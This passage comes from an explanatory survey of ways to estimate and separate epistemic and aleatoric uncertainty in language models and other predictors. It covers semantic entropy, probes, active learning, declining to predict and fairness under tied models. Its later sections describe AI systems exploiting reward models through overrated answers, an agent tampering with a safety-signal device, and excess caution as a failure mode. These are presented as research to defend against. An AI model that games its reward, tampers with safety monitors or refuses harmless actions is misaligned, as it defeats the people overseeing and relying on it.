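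Sampled answers also differ in wording, which has no bearing on whether they are right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure entropy over meanings. They sample ten answers and group two together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by another language model. They then add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy of the totals. A simpler version counts the answers in each group instead of adding up their probabilities.

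In one of their examples, a model was asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples use ten different wordings, and seven name G12C while three name G12D. The entropy over wordings is 2.30 nats, but the entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is only 0.61. If all ten named the same protein, the semantic entropy would be zero.

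Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

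These results show that semantic entropy finds errors, but not that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues say they do not try to separate them. A model asked to name any Swedish lake could give ten different answers, all correct, and the semantic entropy would be high. Farquhar and colleagues also limit their claim to "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. This excludes common misconceptions that a model has learned, because it will repeat them every time.

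Later work has focused on such repeated errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces five wrong answers with the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. It concludes that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. That is correct if all variation in one model's answers counts as noise. But when a question has one right answer and the model's answers vary because it lacks the fact, the variation comes from epistemic uncertainty.

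Repeated errors seriously limit what disagreement between samples can detect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looked at questions that models had answered with false or unsupported claims and counted how often all the samples fell into a single group. The share ranged from 39% on one dataset to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Token probabilities often still gave some warning in these cases, with median token-level uncertainty higher for the false answers than for the sound ones on six of the seven datasets. Neither signal helps when a model repeats the same wrong answer and gives its tokens high probabilities.

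### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Another approach, iterative prompting, estimates a language model's epistemic uncertainty by applying the idea behind pair prediction to prompts. A program adds a possible answer to the prompt and treats a change in the model's next prediction as a sign of missing knowledge. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed the method in *To believe or not to believe your LLM* (2024), which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites.

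Ahdritz and colleagues tested a version for single tokens. For the first sentence about Vänern, they would prompt the model with "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", then a marker that starts a new document, then the unfinished sentence again. They would repeat this with the other likely countries and keep the lowest entropy among the new predictions. A low value means a hint was enough to settle the prediction, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

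They first checked that a network could learn to respond in this way. They trained a small one on two kinds of invented questions, each starting with a digit that marked its kind. Each question of the first kind had a fixed answer, while questions of the second kind had a new random answer each time. After training, the network copied a supplied answer to a fixed-answer question, even if the supplied answer was wrong, but did not change its prediction for the random questions.

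Ordinary text carries no such digit, and nobody knows the true token probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions in their place. They selected tokens on which the small model had an entropy of, for example, 2 to 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. They left out the cases in between.

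The repetition test had an AUROC of 0.71 on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model with a 30-billion-weight model as the reference, compared with 0.56 for the smaller model's own entropy. The AUROC was only 0.61 when the 30-billion model was tested with a 65-billion model as the reference. On Pythia, another family of models, the test scored 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy.

Writers often repeat a phrase within a document, so a model may copy it there for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore added the document marker to make the hint resemble a second, separate source. In one comparison, removing the marker reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. They suggest that the way Pythia handles the marker may be related to the failure, but they don't settle the question. These results come from models released in 2023, so anyone who wants to use the test on a newer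 model would have to check it again.

### Probes for what a larger model could resolve

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. Ahdritz and colleagues used the same labels to train linear probes on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict whether the 65-billion-parameter model would be confident. On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best cutoff on the small model's entropy.

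Without further training, the same probes scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on questions and answers from online forums. The activations therefore contain information about the source of the uncertainty that is missing from the entropy, and that information is not specific to encyclopedia articles. But a probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained to predict whether answers were right did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset, so transfer is not guaranteed for every kind of probe.

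The AUROC of 0.93 was measured without the intermediate cases, which made the task easier than a real application. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. The labels are also limited because if neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain and the label is "aleatoric-like", even though a reference book would give the answer. The probe detects uncertainty that a particular larger model could resolve, which includes part of the model-class gap as well as the estimation gap, but never all of the epistemic uncertainty.

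Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared a probe of this kind with disagreement between language models. They used a larger reference model to estimate how far each prediction was from the truth. For the larger models they studied, disagreement ranked the predictions better than the probe or entropy did. A trained probe still has the advantage of needing only one model. Like the original labels, the comparison misses any error that the reference model also makes.

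### Ensembles of small adapters

Few developers can afford to train a large language model several times. A cheaper option is to keep one trained model fixed and fine-tune several adapters, which are small sets of added weights that modify its calculations. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five LoRA adapters with different random seeds to estimate uncertainty due to missing knowledge. It measures the variation from repeated sampling separately, using semantic entropy, so the effect of the seed in training is not mixed with its effect in sampling. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) calculates the mutual-information term across adapters at every token. When the models write code, most tokens are routine punctuation and keywords, and the adapters' predictions agree on them, so the method concentrates on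 the few positions where the predictions differ.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses five adapters that deliberately differ in which parts of the model they modify, their size, their learning rate, and the random resample of the data they are trained on. Resampling might capture some of the variance across datasets that an ordinary deep ensemble misses. But the paper includes no ensembles that vary only the seed or only the sample, so its results can't show which of these differences made the adapters disagree.

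All the adapters in such an ensemble inherit whatever the fixed model failed to learn. To measure how much disagreement is lost this way, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. Models that separated halfway through had about 63% less disagreement than fully independent ones. When the models separated after 62.5% of the training, pairs of LoRA adapters had only a quarter to a half of the disagreement of pairs in which all the weights continued to train. By the paper's fitted formula, that is roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

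Those figures come from small models continuing their general training. Adapters fine-tuned for a particular task might capture uncertainty about that task reasonably well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study that found good diversity in classification, but they point out that the study's baseline also shared one pretrained model, so the study doesn't show how much disagreement independent training would have produced.

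Even independent models reveal only part of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average model's excess log loss into a visible part, which pooling the models' predictions removes, and an invisible part, which includes the mistakes they share. In the public model families they studied, the fitted curves imply that increasing the number of weights tenfold reduces the visible part by about 24% to 37% and the invisible part by about 42% to 53%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty as models get larger. The size of that share is uncertain because calculating it requires an estimate of the noise in ordinary text.

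### Weight uncertainty during reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, follow three uncertainty estimates through these steps, one of which concerns the weights. It requires only one model. The idea is to calculate how much a token's probability p would change if the weights were slightly different. If every weight has an independent error with the same small variance, then

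variance of p ≈ (variance of one weight) × ‖∇p‖²,

where the gradient ∇p lists how quickly p changes with each weight. For two weights, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) and weight errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of p is 0.05.

This takes far less computation than an ensemble, but the equal variances are a strong assumption. Laplace's method gives a weight a narrow range if the training data determine it closely, while this approximation treats all weights alike. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs x through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p, and the gradient of p with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)x. The epistemic estimate is then proportional to p²(1 − p)²‖x‖², so for inputs of the same length it depends only on p(1 − p), which is the usual estimate of aleatoric variance. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the epistemic estimate to about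 an eighth, regardless of how much data supported the change. A large network's gradient contains more information, but the example shows how the epistemic estimate can rise and fall with the aleatoric one.

The other two estimates are p(1 − p) for the chosen token and the entropy of the whole prediction. Grünefeld and colleagues calculate all three at every step, for both the next token and the model's final answer. They summarise each series of values by features such as its slope and early average, and train a classifier on these features to predict whether the final answer is right.

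On school mathematics problems, the best AUROC was 0.807, and the first 300 tokens alone gave 0.801. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. On logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from 0.519, hardly better than guessing, to 0.799. All five models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. On its own, the epistemic estimate predicted errors slightly less well than either of the two aleatoric estimates. The method may therefore be useful for stopping a failing solution early, but these results offer little evidence that the epistemic estimate isolates missing knowledge.

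### Confidence before the first word

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) try to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it can answer a question. They prompt the model for a yes or no on whether it can answer accurately, and measure the probability of "yes" at several layers of the network and several positions in the question. They then take a weighted average that favours the last layer and the last token. This method, called Internal Confidence, needs no training examples.

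The table compares it with methods that first generate answers, using a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics:

| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.668 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.655 | 9.8 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.685 | 25.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.600 | 151.8 |

The probability of the whole answer did better in this comparison than Internal Confidence, which Chen and colleagues describe as the best score. The advantage of Internal Confidence is speed, which makes it suitable for deciding when to search for documents or pass a question to a larger model. The result shows that semantic entropy's lead in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments does not hold for every model and task.

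The confidence values are less trustworthy than the ranking. On trivia questions, the Qwen model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say they mainly target epistemic uncertainty, and they test only questions with definite answers. Much of the separation between the two kinds of uncertainty comes from this restriction, since few of these questions have several right answers.

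### When the model can ask the user

The restriction doesn't apply when people use a chatbot. A user may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and release dates vary by country. Kirchhof and colleagues use this example to argue that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty suits interactive agents poorly. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous in this way. Sometimes even the task is unclear, because the user hasn't said what kind of answer they want.

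They call this "underspecification uncertainty" and treat it as neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic, because more training would not remove it but asking the user a question might. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5 recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That model is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems, but the argument about missing information doesn't depend on it.

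Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study how an agent should handle such gaps than classify them. An agent has to judge which details the user can supply and how many questions the user will tolerate. If doubt remains, it can list the possible answers in words and explain what would decide between them. They accept that a number works better when the output goes to another program, such as one that withholds answers below a set confidence.

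Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues make a case for keeping the distinction in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, and they count a question to the user as an experiment. For a question x, an answer Y and a clarification C, the reducible part is again the expected fall in entropy:

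H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)].

Suppose a film opened on different dates in two countries, and the user is equally likely to mean either. For the first country, the model gives one date 90% and the other 10%, and for the second it gives the reverse. Before the user clarifies, the two dates are equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. Once the user names a country, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so asking removes 0.53 bits. Further clarification would not remove the remaining 0.47 bits, but a reliable list of release dates would.

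Both parts are epistemic under this definition, and each is paired with the action that would remove it. Other researchers have measured the same fall in entropy and called it aleatoric, because the ambiguity is in the question, not the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this label contradicts the advice to reduce the uncertainty by asking for clarification. Their definition answers much of Kirchhof and colleagues' criticism, because the classification can change when the agent gains or loses a way to find out more.

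The calculated benefit of asking a clarifying question usually depends on the model's own simulations of the user's answers, as do estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove. If the model gives the same wrong date with full confidence whichever country the user might name, the calculated benefit is zero, just as semantic entropy is zero when every sample repeats the same mistake.

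## When does telling the two apart change a decision?

Separating noise from ignorance makes no difference to somebody who must choose once, knows the losses, can't learn anything first and wants the lowest expected loss. If model h has weight w_h and gives outcome y the probability p_h(y), the expected loss of action a is

Σ_h w_h Σ_y p_h(y) ℓ(a, y) = Σ_y p̄(y) ℓ(a, y).

The right-hand side contains only the averaged prediction p̄, so two collections of models with the same average lead to the same choice.

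For example, suppose a ticket costs $45 and pays $100 if a coin's next toss lands heads. One coin is fair. The other has either a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The averaged prediction is 50% for both coins, so the ticket gains $5 on average with either coin and is worth buying.

Now suppose the buyer can pay to see one toss before deciding. A toss of the fair coin gives no information about the next. With the other coin, a head raises the chance of another head to 82%, and the ticket then gains $37 on average. A tail lowers the chance to 18%, and the buyer should keep the $45. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected gain with a preview is half of $37:

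| | Fair coin | Coin with bias 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from buying at once | $5 | $5 |
| Expected gain with a free preview | $5 | $18.50 |
| Value of the preview | $0 | $13.50 |
| Best action if a preview costs $10 | Buy at once | Pay for the preview, then buy only after a head |

A second preview toss would add only $0.45. As with the clinic's treatment decision, a preview is worth nothing if it can't change the choice, for instance if the ticket costs only $5.

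Decision theorists call the value of the preview the expected value of sample information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that several established rules for choosing training data are special cases of it.

### Choosing which cases to label

An active-learning program that always chooses the inputs with the highest total entropy may use all its labels on cases like the fair coin. The usual alternative, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), scores each input by the mutual-information term, which equals the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over models once the label arrives. This term is 0.368 nats for the coin with two possible biases and zero for the fair coin. In the active-learning experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, choosing by BALD gave better predictions than choosing by total entropy.

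BALD also has a weakness, because it values all information about the model equally. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example in which someone wants to predict a curve between 0 and 1 but observes it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve grows without limit, but the information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks towards zero.

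Their correction, the expected predictive information gain or EPIG, measures what a label would reveal about the predictions that matter:

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y* | x, x*)].

Here y is the label of the candidate x, and y* is the label of a case x* drawn at random from those the model will predict. I is the mutual information between the two labels, which is how much learning one is expected to reduce the entropy of the other.

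Consider a clinic with two open questions. For a common type of patient, who will make up 99.9% of future cases, the chance of illness is either 0.7 or 0.3. For a rare type, the other 0.1%, it is either 0.9 or 0.1. In each case both possibilities are equally likely, and answering one question doesn't help with the other. The scores in nats are:

| Patient to label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| Common type | 0.082 | 0.0128 |
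| Rare type | 0.368 | 0.0002 |

BALD would select the rare patient for labeling. EPIG scores the common one nearly 60 times as high, because its label will affect almost every future prediction.

This difference matters most when the pool of unlabelled inputs is large and messy. In a simulation with 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did much worse than picking inputs at random, because it kept choosing extreme ones. EPIG did not have this problem, and it matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets, with both random forests and neural networks. Its lead was especially large when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. The lead persisted even when the program had no separate description of the target cases and drew them from the pool.

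EPIG usually takes more computation for classification, since the program has to consider pairs of labels. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that the calculation is simpler for Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise, because the uncertainty left after a new label doesn't depend on the label's value. In Young's two-region example, where labels from region 0 are useless, both rules correctly give every such label a score of zero, whereas total entropy gives it the highest possible score.

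### The noisy television

An agent that explores its surroundings faces a similar choice, except that it gathers data by acting. One way to encourage it to explore is to reward it for errors in predicting what it will see next. These errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent learns about those places, so the agent should keep moving to new ones.

A standard thought experiment shows how this can fail. A television in the building shows one of two pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can't predict the picture, so its log loss stays at 0.693 nats per press. As its errors everywhere else shrink, the television eventually becomes the largest source of reward in the building.

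The remedy is to reward disagreement between models instead of error. As the agent keeps pressing the button, the models converge on the same probabilities for the next random picture, so the mutual-information term shrinks towards zero, as it does with repeated tosses of a fair coin. An unexplored corridor about which the models still disagree then offers more reward.

Disagreement can mislead the agent too. A television that always showed new films would hold its attention, because it would always have something to learn, however useless. The agent may also ignore a room it has never entered if all its models make the same wrong prediction about what is inside.

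### Declining to predict

A program that can pass difficult cases to somebody else needs a rule for when to do so. Under Chow's classical rule (1970), it declines a case when its expected loss exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose declining when the expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold, δ. Regret is how much greater the program's loss is than the Bayes predictor's.

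For example, every model might give one patient a 50% chance of illness, while half the models give a second patient a 90% chance and the other half give 10%. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the program's expected loss is 0.5 for both patients. A specialist who knew the true probability would also have an expected loss of 0.5 for the first patient, but only 0.1 for the second. The regret is 0 for the first patient and 0.4 for the second, so with δ = 0.2 the program should refer only the second.

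The right rule depends on what happens after a referral. If the specialist charges 0.2 and faces the same noise, referring the first patient gives an expected loss of 0.7, including the charge, compared with 0.5 if the program decides. But if the referral leads to a perfect blood test at the same charge, the expected loss is 0.2 for either patient, and both should have the test. The right rule is then to compare the program's total expected loss with the charge. Epistemic uncertainty alone is the right criterion only when the noise remains after the referral.

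Franc and Paplham prove that their rule minimises expected regret plus the penalty for declining to predict. This regret equals the variance of the models' mean predictions under squared loss, and the mutual-information term under log loss. The mutual-information term is therefore the right quantity for this decision under log loss, even though, as Wimmer and colleagues objected, it is not highest for complete ignorance.

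They tested the rule on simulated cubic curves with noise that varied with the input, averaging over 3,000 trials for each training-set size. At every size, the epistemic rule had the lowest regret on accepted cases, measured across all possible rates of declining. With few examples, declining by total uncertainty did almost as well, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total. With more examples, noise made up most of the total, so declining by total uncertainty increasingly meant declining noisy cases that the program already predicted about as well as possible.

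This confirms the theorem but is weak evidence about practical use. The researchers used the correct prior and the exact noise level in the simulations, and they scored the rules by the quantity their own rule minimises. A neural network would have to estimate the regret, and its estimate would have all the errors of ensembles and approximate posteriors.

### Searching for a high score

Epistemic uncertainty is more dangerous when a program searches for the option that a learned model rates highest. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well under a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This search favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

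Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a trick that the reward model badly overrates. If the program generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 1% chance that the ten include a trick. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 a trick is almost certain to be among them.

An ensemble of reward models helps if its members fall for different tricks. In this example, five reward models score four answers, and the tricks have a true quality of −5:

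| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 |
| Trick that fools one model | 10 from one, −5 from four | −2 | −5 |
| Trick that fools one model badly | 40 from one, −5 from four | 4 | −5 |
| Trick that fools all five | 10 from all five | 10 | 10 |

Averaging the scores rejects the first trick but ranks the second above the good answer. Using the lowest score rejects both. Neither rule rejects the last trick, and the models' disagreement doesn't reveal it.

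*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such rules with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When the program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented overoptimisation. Plain averaging led to overoptimisation when 25% of the preference labels were noisy. With PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the language model itself, the lowest-score and penalty rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving far from the original language model.

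*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* takes up the errors that the members share. For M models whose errors have a shared part with variance c² and independent parts with variance s², the variance of the averaged error is

c² + s²/M.

If both variances are 0.5, five models reduce the total from 1 to 0.6, and 50 models reduce it to 0.51. Adding more models can't take it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that some shared errors are harmless. If every model overrates all the answers to a question by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Shared errors do harm when they favour some answers over others.

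In earlier experiments that the paper cites, ensembles worked best when their members already differed before reward-model training began. This fits Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that language models disagree less the more training they share. However, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that several small output layers on one shared network did as well as a full ensemble in initial experiments, with less time and memory. With this design, any mistake in the shared network can affect every score.

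### Checking an action against cautious hypotheses

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio extends the same worry to AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. He argues that maximum likelihood training may settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well, because the training objective doesn't require the model to keep them. Even unlimited observations can be consistent with several causal explanations. If one of the ignored explanations is right and predicts that an action will kill people, the system may take that action with complete confidence. Bengio proposes that a system represent many hypotheses and reject an action if any plausible one predicts major harm.

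Acting on the most cautious theory goes further than minimising expected loss. If ten theories are equally plausible and one predicts certain disaster while the others predict none, the averaged probability of disaster is 10%, which is enough to rule out most actions when the loss is large. Under the most cautious theory, the probability is 100%. Using that figure protects against the possibility that this theory is right, however little weight it has.

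Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn the idea into a bound. For each theory, they multiply its posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and they pick the theory with the largest product:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
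| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The averaged probability of harm is 0.064, but the cautious theory, B, gives 0.50. The true theory's product can't exceed the cautious theory's product. With enough independent data, the true theory also has the highest posterior probability, so it can't give harm a higher probability than the cautious theory does. In the table, the bound holds if A is true but fails if C is true, because there is not yet enough data to show that C is right. The theorem guarantees that the bound eventually holds, but it doesn't specify how much data that takes.

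A second bound covers data that are not independent, such as the results of an agent's own actions. Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory is kept if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With α = 0.05, A and B remain and the bound is 0.50. Lowering α to 0.005 also keeps C and raises the bound to 1. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

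Both results assume that the candidate theories can be listed, that the true one is among them with a prior probability above zero, and that the posterior is exact. The first bound also needs independent data and theories that all make different predictions.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the second bound prevented most explosions by forbidding almost every action. With a medium α, it performed much like a simple check of the averaged probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005, because each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024. Settings with a strong guarantee therefore let the agent do very little in this game.

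The threshold for acceptable harm also matters. Even a check that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the threshold was a 10% risk per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The most serious objection is that the right hypothesis may be missing. Bengio accepts that this is the main danger, since a missing right hypothesis can make the system confidently wrong, while an extra wrong one can only make it too cautious. Drawing more hypotheses from the same network won't find the missing ones, because the network gives them almost no probability. He suggests searching more widely and including every theory in the scientific literature, but that would still leave out theories nobody has thought of.

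Computation is another obstacle, since nobody can calculate an exact posterior over realistic theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues hope neural networks can learn to estimate the required probabilities, but the estimates will contain errors. They ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, which is the same problem as the overrated answers.

They also list excess caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One suggestion is to let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Refusing to act can also be harmful, for instance if a patient will die without a risky treatment, so a complete check would have to compare the risks of acting and doing nothing.

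The approach is most useful where ordinary data fit competing hypotheses equally well. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories of a safety signal, one in which it means that harm has occurred and another in which it means only that a device has recorded harm. The theories make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the device, so maximum likelihood could return either one. A small enough α keeps both, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the system can avoid tampering from the start.

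### People judged by one of many tied models

When a model decides who gets a loan, a job or medical care, the person affected may care less about expected loss than about why this model was used rather than another. Suppose a lender has 100 models that perform equally well. Sixty would approve a certain applicant, but the lender happens to use one of the forty that would reject them.

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of model is unfair. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice isn't arbitrary if the model serves the lender's purpose. They accept that it may be unfair for other reasons, such as when many lenders use the same model and turn away the same people.

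A majority vote of the models would approve this applicant, and the result would no longer depend on a random seed. But an applicant whom only forty models approve would be refused every time. If each lender instead picks one of the models at random, as Creel and Hellman have proposed, that second applicant has a 40% chance of approval from each lender, and the chance that ten lenders all refuse is 0.6%. But the first applicant's chance with any one lender falls from 100% to 60%.

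With disclosure, the lender keeps its decision but tells applicants how many of the tied models would have decided otherwise. The first applicant could then ask for a review or supply another document, which may be the easiest way to settle the question. The lender would need to explain the number, because it depends on the lender's tolerance and search for alternatives. Disclosure could also have legal consequences, because under US disparate-impact law a company that defends a discriminatory model as accurate may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

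All three responses depend on models disagreeing, and Jain and colleagues found little disagreement in a study of medical care. They used a partly synthetic version of a hospital's records to simulate choosing 250 of 1,000 patients for a care programme. About 320 patients qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses in the following year. A typical model chose about 219 of them and missed about 100. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not chosen by any model, depending on how the researchers generated the alternative models. At the upper end of that range, the other models also missed almost everyone whom a typical model missed.

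Averaging the models' scores did not broaden the selection. The chosen patients were older than those in a random selection with as many qualified people. That comparison is demanding because it uses knowledge of who later became ill, which a hospital doesn't have when it chooses patients.

A lottery near the cutoff did somewhat better. It gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and filled the rest by drawing patients from the next group, with better odds for higher scores. Jain and colleagues report that this lost around 1% of the qualified patients chosen, although the loss was closer to two percentage points in one setting. They also report that the lottery beat every set of tied models on their fairness measures, but their results include exceptions when 25% of patients got places and 55% qualified.

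Among equally sick patients, all the tied models gave Black patients lower scores than White patients. Choosing a different model, averaging the models or picking one at random can't correct an error they all share. The researchers recommend better data on the patients the models underrate, including data on the barriers that keep them from getting care.
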